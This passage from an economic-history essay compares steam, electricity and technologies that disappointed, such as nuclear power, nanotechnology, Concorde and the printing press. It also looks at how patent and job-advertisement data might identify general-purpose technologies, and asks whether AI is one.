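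This explanation is weakest on the role of science in the early decades. The inventors of the textile machines needed mechanical skill but hardly any theory. Gustave Adolphe Hirn, a pioneer of the theory of heat, said it was of little use to steam engineers even after physicists had worked it out. Nuvolari explains that each industry's special requirements already determined most of an engine's design. Craft skill and a habit of systematic experiment probably contributed more than science before 1850. After that, the chemical and electrical industries fit Mokyr's description much better.

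A change in how people think is also hard to date. Bouscasse and colleagues find the cultural explanations roughly consistent with growth from 1600, but note that these theories do not predict a clear starting point. Unlike coal, trade and secure property, the cultural explanations account for why people kept inventing things.

### Steam and electricity compared

The economist Robert Gordon makes the best case for ranking electricity higher. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that daily life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than in any other century. In 1870 a typical American household carried its own water, lit its rooms with flames and depended on horses. By 1940 most city homes had electric light, running water and a flush toilet, and many families had a car. Electricity was only one cause, along with the internal combustion engine, sanitation and modern medicine.

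The income figures support Gordon. DeLong estimates that world GDP per person grew by a factor of about three and a half in the nineteenth century and almost ten in the twentieth. By Gordon's figures, American output per hour grew 1.8 percent a year in 1870–1920 and 2.8 percent a year in 1920–70. British output per worker had grown only 1.1 percent a year in 1830–60, when the railways were spreading.

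But British growth started from only 0.2 percent a year in 1760–1800, so it rose more than fivefold, while American growth in the electric era rose by a little over half. In percentage points, the increases were similar, at 0.9 and 1.0. People's incomes grew more in the electric era, but the pattern of growth changed in the earlier British period. The agricultural and industrial revolutions usually get their special status because they changed that pattern.

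Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez argued that technologies change an economy in clusters, each with its own machines, materials, source of power and way of organising firms. Perez counts five such surges: water-powered cotton mills from 1771, steam and railways from 1829, steel and electricity from 1875, oil and mass production from 1908, and computing from 1971. Robert Ayres (1990) also found five transformations. The first was a shift from charcoal and water power to coal, and the third included electricity, steel and the internal combustion engine.

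These schemes help explain why the search for one decisive machine fails. In David Landes's history, the Industrial Revolution combined mechanisation, steam power and new materials such as iron, and Nuvolari observes that mechanisation came first. But the schemes present steam and electricity as successive members of one series, so they don't explain why growth changed so much more at the start of the series. Nuvolari also objects that some clusters developed over more than a century, too slowly to match the fifty-year waves of growth that Freeman wanted to explain, and that nobody has measured the links within the clusters. Perez has since dropped the claim that each surge should show up in the growth figures.

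The best-supported answer is that steam was one of a cluster of technologies that appeared during two lasting changes, and electricity arrived after both. British inventors had begun to build systematically on one another's work, and coal was freeing the economy from its dependence on land. Steam engines helped coal do this by turning its heat into motion. By the time Thomas Edison sold electric power in 1882, land had already lost about half its importance in British production. Power stations got much of their energy from coal and steam, so electricity changed how people delivered and used energy more than where it came from.

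Electricity came from the new method of invention and then improved it. For example, scientists needed electrical equipment to produce X-rays, and X-ray crystallography has contributed to more than twenty Nobel Prizes, including the one for the structure of DNA. Without electricity and the other new technologies of its time, growth might have faded by 1900. If so, they were as necessary as steam, although their contribution appears in the data as growth continuing rather than starting.

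We can't tell from history whether the method of invention or the escape from the limits of land mattered more, because Britain went through both at once. Song ironmasters had coal, and Dutch merchants had secure property and skilled craftsmen, but neither society had the full combination. Electricity shows that a technology can spread to every part of life without changing the basic pattern of growth, if the economy has already removed its tightest limit and people already know how to keep inventing.

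## Why did some heralded technologies change less than expected?

Steam, electricity and computers all became important, so comparing them with one another cannot show which of their shared traits mattered. Any of those traits may be just as common among technologies that disappointed. Researchers who study only successes will miss this because of selection bias.

A slow start is weak evidence that a technology will eventually transform the economy. Supporters of a disappointing new technology often point out that steam, electricity and computers all took decades to reach their largest effect. But suppose that 5 out of 100 promising technologies transform the economy, and that all 5 start slowly. If 60 of the other 95 also start slowly, a slow starter has a 5 in 65 chance of succeeding, or about 8 percent, which is hardly better than the 5 percent chance for a technology picked at random.

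Nobody can work out how many heralded technologies fell short, because people have forgotten most of the failures. The well-documented disappointments are also unusual, since most got far enough for governments to spend heavily on them. Nuclear power is the best documented.

### What nuclear power promised

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". A few days later, he told reporters that cheap power from fission might be "close at hand". Defenders of the industry later suggested that Strauss had meant fusion, which was still a secret programme in 1954, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by agency historian Thomas Wellock, finds no sign of this in Strauss's papers.

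Power companies did not believe that nuclear power would make electricity very cheap. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were free, someone would have to pay for the power station and the wires. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) puts construction at 60 to 80 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity.

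Nuclear reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), but this was only 9 percent of the world's electricity. The share was about 17 percent in the mid-1990s. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia.

### A new way to make the same electricity

Like a coal-fired station, a nuclear power station boils water to turn a turbine and sends its electricity through the same grid. Customers could use this electricity without changing anything, but it did not let them do anything new. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that nuclear capacity reduced the number of coal-fired plants and the pollution they caused. Cleaner air is a large benefit, but it did not lead other industries to reorganise or invent.

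Engineers did look for other uses. Reactors work without air, so navies could build submarines that stay under water for months. Hospitals use isotopes that reactors make. But the United States gave up on a nuclear-powered bomber in 1961 after spending about $1 billion, and nuclear merchant ships never covered their costs.

Because nuclear power had so few new uses, the gain would have been limited even if it had been as cheap as promised. Suppose a country spends 3 percent of its income on electricity, half for generation and half for wires and billing. If reactors had halved the cost of generation, the social saving would have been a one-time gain of 0.75 percent of income. This leaves out anything people might have invented to use the cheaper power, but customers' bills would have fallen by only a quarter, which is a modest incentive to invent.

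### Why building reactors became more expensive

Engineers expected reactors to get cheaper with practice, as many manufactured goods do. They express this as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^n

One industry guideline assumes that the cost of a nuclear plant falls 6 percent each time the total built doubles, so a plant that first cost 100 would cost 83 after three doublings. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated that costs for 107 American plants instead rose 115 percent with each doubling, which would take the same plant from 100 to 994. Repeating a design did not help either. In three of the four most common American designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

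These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. Construction times also lengthened, so the increase was larger with interest included.

France had a better chance of keeping costs down. A single state-owned utility ordered 58 reactors in batches, starting from a proven American design. Safety rules were stable, and the public had little influence. By 2000, reactors supplied almost 80 percent of French electricity. Yet *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler 2010) showed that construction costs had risen there too. Grubler's 2012 summary, *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, gives cost estimates for each reactor series.

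| Series | Size (megawatts) | Reactors | Average construction time | Cost per kilowatt (1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 63 months | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 65 months | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 67 months | 6,500 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 months | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 months | 8,400 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 126 months | 11,000–13,300 |

Grubler mainly blames design changes for the rising cost of French reactors. The utility wanted larger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French equipment in them, and the state research agency wanted technological leadership. Each change made some of the builders' experience less useful, and the N4, an entirely new design, did so the most. The changes made reactors safer, but Grubler thinks safety explains little of the extra cost. He also suspects that rising costs are inherent to nuclear power, not specific to France. Reactors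 are huge, complex and built on site, so crews can't make thousands of nearly identical copies, as factories do with solar panels.

*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used costs that the French national audit office published in 2012 and found a smaller rise than Grubler had. It also found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type, whereas Grubler's estimates rose by a third across the three 900-megawatt series. Neither set of figures is very good. Grubler had to infer each reactor's cost from yearly spending, while the auditors gave costs only for pairs of reactors and left out some €10 billion of engineering and start-up expenses.

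The broadest challenge came from Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. Their summary for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, describes overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much less in several of these countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nothing about nuclear technology makes its costs rise.

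Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era. The Korean figures came from the national utility, and no outsider had audited them. They also argued that falling costs in the 1950s and 1960s are weak evidence about later plants, because the early demonstration reactors were far smaller.

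China has since become a second exception. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, collected costs from public sources and found that they halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. Chinese companies gradually replaced imported parts with domestic ones, some at half the price, and they usually finish a reactor in five or six years. Neither country's figures come from audited accounts, but together they make it unlikely that costs must always rise. Both countries had powerful state-backed builders that kept using similar designs, whereas France kept its designs similar only at first.

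### How far did regulation hold nuclear power back?

American regulators multiplied their requirements for nuclear plants in the 1970s. The Institute for Progress reports that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many changes applied to plants already under construction, so crews had to tear out finished work. Builders at the Diablo Canyon plant in California needed an engineer to approve a new drawing before they could move a part that was in the way, and they did this thousands of times.

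Some of the new rules corrected serious mistakes. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault. Politics also affected regulation. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American licensing records, finds that scrutiny of the nuclear industry intensified around 1970. It also finds that plants waited 9 percent longer for permission to operate where state involvement in licensing was one standard deviation higher.

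*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, written for the Breakthrough Institute by Ted Nordhaus, who also co-wrote the seven-country study, makes the strongest case against the regulators. American reactor costs rose in two steps, each after a major change in the rules. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that regulators had to review each reactor's environmental effects. Plants finished under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25 percent more. The second step followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Plants under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of plants finished earlier.

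That last comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect. If two plants were begun in the same year, the one with more problems was more likely to be unfinished in 1979, and so to fall into the expensive group. Koomey and colleagues also point out that power companies had made 40 percent of their cancellations before the accident, when demand for electricity was already hard to predict.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure directly how much regulation contributed to the rising cost of building American nuclear plants. They found that indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. They also examined one component, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. Safety inspectors' interference with the work accounted for about 30 percent of the rise in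 its cost between 1976 and 2017. Design changes and productivity that fell for other reasons accounted for most of the rest. In one survey, workers blamed missing materials and tools for 27 percent of their unproductive time.

The 30 percent covers only direct interference, and some of the design changes were also made partly for safety, so the full share is higher. The figure also comes from a single component that made up 3 or 4 percent of a plant's cost. Liu and colleagues estimate that American costs rose about tenfold, while Grubler estimates that French costs rose by a factor of two and a half to three. If the French increase shows what happens under stable rules, American conditions multiplied costs by roughly another three or four. Those conditions include regulation, but also dozens of utilities, each with its own contractors.

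Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, argues that nuclear power's costs were falling quickly until the late 1960s, and that the world lost substantial benefits when the trend reversed. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, calls the rise in American costs a policy choice, since other countries avoided it. Regulation and politics clearly delayed American reactors and made them more expensive, but nobody has shown that these were the main cause everywhere.

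Nuclear power supplies 9 percent of the world's electricity. In France its share reached nearly 80 percent, yet the French economy did not grow much faster than its neighbours'. Productivity growth slowed there after the early 1970s, as it did across western Europe. The French case suggests that fewer rules on nuclear power would have given other countries cleaner air and perhaps cheaper power, but not a transformed economy.

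### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons deeply changed war and diplomacy, but no country has used them in war since 1945 (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). They have also spread less than people feared. President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten ever have, although dozens could build them, and one of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

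The effects of nuclear weapons stayed in one domain because a nuclear explosion releases all its energy at once, which is useful for little except destruction. Treaties and inspections helped to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, but they do not explain why the effects were so narrow. The United States carried out 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973 in search of peaceful uses, such as digging harbours and freeing natural gas from rock, but radioactive contamination made the results impossible to sell. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that few people regard either nuclear weapons or nuclear power as a general-purpose technology. Both rely on the same science, but neither prompted much invention in other industries.

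### Nanotechnology and supersonic flight

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, looked far more general. Jan Youtie, Maurizio Iacopetta and Stuart Graham tested this in a 2008 paper, *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*. They looked for the usual traits of a general-purpose technology, partly by examining which later patents cited nanotechnology patents. The standard measure of breadth in such work is the generality index:

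generality = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of citations from each field

If all the citations come from one field, the index is 1 − 1² = 0. If they come equally from four fields, it is 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. Youtie and colleagues found that nanotechnology had about as broad an influence as computers, and thought it might be an emerging general-purpose technology.

Nanotechnology now has many uses, including coatings, computer chips and the fatty particles that carry the active ingredient of some Covid-19 vaccines. In 2001, officials at the US National Science Foundation forecast a market of $1 trillion by 2015, and the consultancy Lux Research counted more than that in 2013. But such totals include the full price of any product that contains a nanomaterial, even if the material is only a coating.

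Patent citations show where inventors found an idea useful, but not how much money it saved or how many firms reorganised to use it, so they could not have revealed that nanotechnology would change less than expected. The term "nanotechnology" also covers many unrelated techniques that have only their scale in common, so some of its breadth comes from the definition. Like lasers, most nanomaterials improved products that companies already made, without requiring them to change much else.

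Supersonic passenger flight had one use, and its costs never fell far enough for it to spread widely. Concorde, which Britain and France developed together, carried about 100 passengers across the Atlantic in three and a half hours, half the usual time. It burned about as much fuel on the crossing as a Boeing 747 carrying four times as many passengers. Only 14 aircraft entered airline service, all with the two countries' national airlines, and they flew from 1976 to 2003.

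Legal limits also reduced the market. Because of sonic booms, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. A larger market might have paid for quieter and more efficient aircraft, as supporters of supersonic travel argue. But the ban did not cover flights over the ocean, and no other airline bought Concorde for those routes either, so fuel costs were probably the more basic obstacle. Even cheap supersonic aircraft would only have shortened trips between the same airports.

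### The printing press

The printing press changed European culture enormously but had no visible effect on national economic growth. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, more than 200 European cities had presses and the price of books had fallen by about two thirds. Printed pamphlets spread the Reformation, and scholars in different countries could work from identical texts. But Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity did not start to grow until about 1600.

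In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities with printing presses by 1500 grew about 60 percent faster over the following century than similar cities without them. They had not been growing faster beforehand. Printers might still have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also compared cities by their distance from Mainz. The first printers had learned the secret craft there, so nearby cities tended to get presses sooner, whatever their prospects. This comparison also showed a large effect on growth. Dittmar suggests that printed manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping helped merchants, who gathered where books were made.

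Faster growth in these cities does not imply faster growth for a whole country, since a merchant who moves to a printing city reduces the population of another place. Books were also a tiny part of the economy, so even a large fall in their price would hardly show in national output, just as steam hardly did before 1830.

The press also depended on readers. The historian David Cressy estimated that only about 30 percent of English men and 10 percent of women could sign their names in the 1640s. Schools took centuries to raise those rates. Printing probably contributed to the later growth of science and technology, but that growth was so gradual that printing's contribution is almost impossible to measure.

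### Which explanation fits which case

| Technology | Breadth of use | Trend in cost | Need for complementary investment | Public or legal resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Narrow, mostly electricity for existing grids | Rose in most countries after about 1970, but fell in South Korea and China | Large for builders, almost none for users | Strong in the United States, weak in France and China |
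| Nuclear weapons | One domain | Mattered little, since governments paid for security | Very large, in bombers, missiles and submarines | Treaties against testing and spread |
| Nanotechnology | Wide, but within existing products | Differed between materials | Usually small | Slight |
| Supersonic flight | One use | Stayed high | Large for manufacturers, small for passengers | Ban on flights over land |
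| Printing press | Wide | Fell quickly | Large and slow, in literacy and schools | Censorship in much of Europe |

Resistance, the most popular explanation for why nuclear power and supersonic flight changed less than expected, best explains why they were used so little. Even if they had been widely adopted, most of the economy would have stayed the same because they had few uses. Nanotechnology had many uses and met little resistance, but it still brought mostly small improvements. The printing press needed more readers and more time to have the effects people expected.

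The need for complementary investment delayed the gains from electricity, but the technologies that disappointed suggest that this need can also be a sign that a technology could change a lot. Much of the gain from electric motors came from rebuilding factories around them. Users of nuclear power, Concorde and most nanomaterials had to change almost nothing, because these technologies gave them little that was new.

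Railways are an exception. They also required little adjustment from their users, but they cut the cost of a service that nearly every business bought and opened markets that businesses could not reach before. A technology that users can adopt with little adjustment may still matter a great deal, but only if it greatly lowers the cost of something the whole economy needs.

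## Could people at the time tell which technologies would matter most?

The traits that set steam and electricity apart are useful for prediction only if people can recognize them early. In the past, inventors and firms often missed the main uses of their own technologies, and commentators predicted revolutions that never happened. Economists have since looked for early signs of general-purpose technologies in patents and job advertisements, and have applied the same methods to AI.

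### Inventors and firms who guessed wrong

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which people knew an invention worked but misjudged what it would be used for.

| Technology | What people expected | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Alexander Graham Bell called his 1876 patent "Improvements in Telegraphy", and the telegraph company Western Union declined to buy it for $100,000 | Everyday conversation |
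| Radio | Guglielmo Marconi expected shipping companies, navies and newspapers to send private messages | Broadcasting |
| Transistor | *The New York Times* suggested in 1948 that it might improve hearing aids | Computers |
| Computer | The usual view before 1950 was that a few machines could meet the whole world's demand | Business and home use |
| Laser | Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first refused to patent it because telephones did not use light | Fibre-optic cables |

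Rosenberg's main explanation is that new technologies start out crude. The first electronic digital computer, ENIAC, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Few customers would ever have wanted such a machine, so a low forecast was reasonable for the computer as it then was, but forecasters overlooked how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers could become. Leading scientists made the same mistake about jet engines. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year, British engineers were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

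A technology's uses also depend on other inventions. Lasers were of little use to telephone companies until engineers developed glass fibres that could carry light over long distances. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000. The lawyers at Bell Labs would have had to foresee glass fibres like these to see the laser's value.

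People also tend to think of a new technology as an addition to the one it will replace. In the 1830s and 1840s, many saw railways as a way to bring goods to canals. Others thought only of the problem an invention was meant to solve. Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer, built machines to solve equations. In 1956 he wrote that if the same basic design also suited a department store's billing, it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever encountered.

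Some people did guess right. David Sarnoff, who later ran the radio company RCA, imagined radio bringing music and news to every household. But nobody at the time could know that his vision was more accurate than Marconi's.

Rosenberg calls this evidence "anecdotal", and he chose only technologies that became important, so his sample is bound to contain many underestimates and few overestimates. In a published comment on the paper, Mokyr gave examples of the opposite error, such as many people's expectation in the mid-twentieth century that space travel would be common by the 1990s.

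### Revolutions that did not follow

Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* lists several revolutions that people have announced since the Second World War, based on nuclear power, computers, space flight and undersea exploration. The essay casts doubt on all of them, but anyone who dismissed the whole list would have been wrong about computers.

The main example is electricity in the 1920s. In 1925 Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, proposed a statewide network of giant power stations. He predicted that electricity would enter every part of daily life "from the cradle to the grave", which was correct. He also predicted that it would reverse the growth of slums and mass factory labour. Henry Ford wanted to break up the cities and opened small water-powered factories in Michigan villages, including one where 17 men made screws and carburettor parts.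 The writer Lewis Mumford thought that motors on individual machines would let small country workshops replace big-city assembly lines.

Electricity instead gave cities lifts, street lighting and underground trains, which let even more people live and work there. Invention & Technology blames the mistaken prediction on a belief that society simply adapts to technology. The owners of large factories had their own plans for electricity, and power companies earned more in cities than on farms.

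Pinchot, Ford and Mumford recognized that electricity was important but mispredicted how it would change society. They also recognized its importance late, since electric motors already supplied more than half of the power in American factories by 1919.

Rosenberg made a more useful forecast in 1996, when he suggested that the computer's greatest benefits might still be ahead. Electricity had taken about 40 years to raise factory productivity, and the first microprocessor was only about 25 years old. The comparison worked, as computers made their largest measured contribution to American growth in 1996–2001. But the same argument would have been wrong for nuclear power, whose first commercial reactors were then 40 years old.

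### Did small effects give warning of large ones?

Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Britain's first major railway opened in 1830. For much of that time, people regarded the engine only as a pump. In 1760 British steam engines supplied 5,000 horsepower and water wheels supplied 70,000, so the amount of power steam provided gave little indication of how important it would become.

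Steam power's growth was a better guide to its future importance than its early size. By 1800 it had grown from one fourteenth of water power's total to more than a quarter. At that rate, steam would have caught up with water in about 1835, and it actually did so by about 1830. These are modern estimates that nobody had in 1800, and nobody could have predicted railways from them. Extrapolation also fails for some other technologies. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity rose quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, then stalled and fell.

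Most important technologies began with one or two narrow uses, but so did many that never went further. Reaching one level of the three-level scale also does not show that a technology will reach the next. Nuclear weapons changed little beyond war and diplomacy, and electricity changed most of daily life but not the pattern of growth. Steam's spread from mines to mills and then railways was better evidence of its importance than its success in mines, because each new use showed that the engine was useful for more than pumping water.

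Sudden progress is one possible sign that a technology will matter. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of nearly 40 technological trends. It found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single jump. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. The survey also found about fifty smaller or less certain jumps. Large jumps do happen, then, but they are uncommon. They are probably rarer in a typical technology than in this sample, because the researchers looked partly at cases that people had suggested as likely jumps.

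A jump on one measure is weak evidence of how widely a technology will matter. In one set of ten such jumps, two came from an exceptionally large ship and an exceptionally long bridge. The largest came from nuclear weapons and equaled thousands of years of earlier progress in the energy released per pound of explosive, but their effects stayed mostly in one domain. Steam had much broader effects, though most of its improvements were gradual.

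### Signs in patents

Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, looked for general-purpose technologies (GPTs) among nearly three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. They began with the 780 that later patents had cited most, about one in 3,700, and selected those in the top fifth on three measures: the patent's generality index, which is high when patents from many fields cite it; the generality of the patents that cited it; and how fast patenting in its class grew over the next five years.

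Twenty patents passed, 18 of them in information and communication technology. Seven covered modern kinds of software and four communication and trade over the internet. Hall and Trajtenberg called this a qualified success.

However, the measures gave conflicting results when used separately. The generality index mostly picked out chemicals, partly because the patent office divides chemistry into many closely related classes, so citations between them look like wide influence. Growth in the citing fields picked out computing. Hall and Trajtenberg had also expected patents on general-purpose technologies to collect citations slowly, but looking for slow citation picked out old, slow-moving fields such as packaging. They had no rule for combining the measures and could judge the result only by whether it matched what people already believed about computers.

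Patents also need years to collect citations. The generality index comes out too low when there are few of them, so Hall and Trajtenberg corrected it:

corrected generality = generality × N ÷ (N − 1)

Here N is the number of citations. If a patent has two citations from different fields, its index is 0.5 and its corrected value is 1. If both come from the same field, both values are 0. The corrected value for a patent with two citations can therefore only be 1 (perfectly general) or 0 (not general at all), which makes the measure almost useless for a new invention.

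Long delays also make a technology's influence hard to measure, as a study of electricity shows. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined 1920s patents belonging to publicly traded companies. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017) reports that they rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. But the citations they used dated from 1976–2002, according to *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022). An electrical patent could have inspired many inventions in the 1930s without being cited half a century later.

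Petralia studied American patents granted from 1860 to 1930 without using citations. Electrical and electronic inventions rose from about 1 percent of patents in 1850 to nearly 10 percent in 1930. On his measures, electricity had the traits of a general-purpose technology. He also found that incomes and wages rose more in counties where electrical invention spread.

*Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data* (Petralia, 2020) developed this into three measures that researchers can calculate without waiting for citations: the growth in a technology's patents, how widely its vocabulary appears in other patents, and how often patents combine it with other technologies. Industries that adopted more of the general-purpose technologies identified this way also grew faster. *GPT Indicators* (Petralia, 2020) describes the accompanying dataset, which has yearly figures since 1920 for every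 class of US patent, so researchers can see how a technology would have scored at the time.

Petralia tested these measures on electricity and computing, the standard examples. The tests show that the measures work for general-purpose technologies that everyone already accepts, but not that anyone could have used them to identify those technologies beforehand. Even a correct identification would not have told anyone where the gains would appear. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found that the spread of electric power brought no general boost to productivity.

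### Signs in job advertisements

Patents record inventions but don't show whether firms use them, so Goldfarb and colleagues used 202 million online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 to October 2019. They compared 21 technologies from the consultancy Gartner's yearly "hype cycle", a chart of technologies that are attracting attention.

They measured breadth with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every industry has an equal share of the advertisements and 1 if a single industry has them all. A low coefficient for all jobs suggested wide use, and a low coefficient for research jobs suggested that many industries were inventing with the technology. They used the number of research jobs, and their share of all jobs that mentioned the technology, as a sign of continuing improvement.

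In 2019 machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, had more advertisements for research jobs than any other technology on the list, and these were spread across many industries. Over 10 percent of machine-learning job advertisements were for research, compared with about 2 percent of all job advertisements. Telecommunications, robotics and cloud computing scored well on some measures but had smaller shares of research jobs. Machine learning appeared so often alongside related skills, such as data science, that Goldfarb and colleagues judged the whole group likely to be a general-purpose technology.

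Nanotechnology was among the least widespread technologies, although citations to its patents had once looked as broad as those for computers. The job measures also predicted patent measures five years later, even after accounting for earlier patents. The evidence was strongest for growth in patenting and weaker for breadth.

But the method gave only a few years' warning. In 2010 machine learning was not yet widespread and would not have stood out. Its commercial promise became clear in 2012, when deep learning, a form of machine learning, did very well in an image-recognition contest. Quantum computing also scored badly in 2019, perhaps because it was still at an early stage. The method ranks technologies but sets no threshold for which ones qualify. It was also applied only to technologies from Gartner's charts, which people had already noticed.

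### Does AI qualify?

Vannuccini and Prytkova answered no, using evidence from almost the same period. They accepted that AI had many uses but argued that most industries used it very little. In 2019, 2.4 percent of US job advertisements in the information industry were for AI jobs, the highest share of any industry, compared with 0.1 percent in construction. In a government survey for 2017, only 2.8 percent of American firms were using or testing machine learning.

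These figures don't contradict the job-advertisement study. Goldfarb and colleagues measured how evenly jobs were spread across industries, while Vannuccini and Prytkova measured how much each industry relied on AI. Many industries used AI, but each relied on it only a little. Electricity would also have failed the reliance test in 1899, when electric motors supplied 5 percent of the power in American factories. Many more firms use AI now than in 2017, so this part of Vannuccini and Prytkova's argument has weakened.

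Vannuccini and Prytkova also argued that AI was not essential, because firms could do most of its tasks with people or older software. They expected the delays in using a general-purpose technology to come from its users, but said AI's delays came mainly from its suppliers, who lacked data, hardware and skilled staff. By these criteria, steam would not have qualified as a general-purpose technology until well into the nineteenth century. British industry still got as much power from water as from steam in 1830, and steam was delayed largely because engineers took a long time to make cheaper engines.

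They prefer to call AI a "large technical system", one whose parts (algorithms, computing power and data) must develop together. That is a fair description, but historians developed the idea largely by studying electricity networks, so a technology can be both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology. More importantly, they argue that AI can take part in inventing by searching through possible combinations of knowledge, whereas the theory of general-purpose technologies describes only how a technology encourages others to invent.

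Later patent studies mostly support calling AI a general-purpose technology, but they disagree about which patents count as AI. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of identifying AI among US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

| Method | AI patents found |
|---|---|
| Keywords for neural networks, robotics and language processing | 54,000 |
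| Citations to scientific research on AI | 178,000 |
| Keywords and technical codes chosen by the World Intellectual Property Organization | 159,000 |
| A machine-learning program trained by the US patent office | 595,000 |

Together the four methods found 732,000 AI patents, but only 1.37 percent of them, or about 10,000, appeared in all four sets. AI had the traits of a general-purpose technology on every method, most clearly when the researchers used keywords. This could mean that the result is robust, or that the test is easy to pass, since four such different sets of patents all passed it. AI patenting had sped up on two of the methods and recently slowed on the other two.

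*Automation and related technologies* (Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli, 2022) examined US patent applications published between 2002 and 2019 and found that robotics and AI did not amount to a technological revolution. By contrast, PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports a June 2025 analysis by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of AI that produces text, images and other content. The analysis found that this kind of AI is widely used, keeps improving and tends to prompt further inventions. Software had 32,780 of the patents in that analysis, but the life and medical sciences had 5,994 and banking and finance had 1,420.

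None of these studies identifies technologies early and then tracks which ones change the economy. The patents and advertisements show where inventors and employers expect a technology to be useful, but those expectations were also high for several of the technologies that disappointed.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that AI is a general-purpose technology, but allow in a footnote that it may be only an extension of information technology, or not general-purpose at all. To predict who will adopt a technology, they ask what it makes cheaper. Their answer for AI is prediction, meaning filling in missing information, as when a bank judges whether a payment is fraudulent. That description fits the uses AI had in the 2010s well. Language models also work by predicting the next word, but few people who thought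 of AI as cheap prediction in 2018 would have guessed that it would soon be writing software.

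## Why did earlier technologies leave growth near 2 percent, and what could change that?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a nearly twentyfold increase. The long-run growth rate stayed about the same as Americans adopted electricity, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers. The economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive.

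The rate is steady only over long periods. Output per hour grew faster in the electric era than before it, though output per person sped up less because people worked fewer hours. Countries that are catching up can grow much faster by adopting technology that others have developed. But no technology has moved the leading economy to a lasting rate of, say, 4 percent.

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary of Jones's article, suggests that all these inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. AI might then be the next invention that keeps growth at that rate. Jones calls this "business as usual" and considers it pessimistic but possible.

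### The tasks left to people

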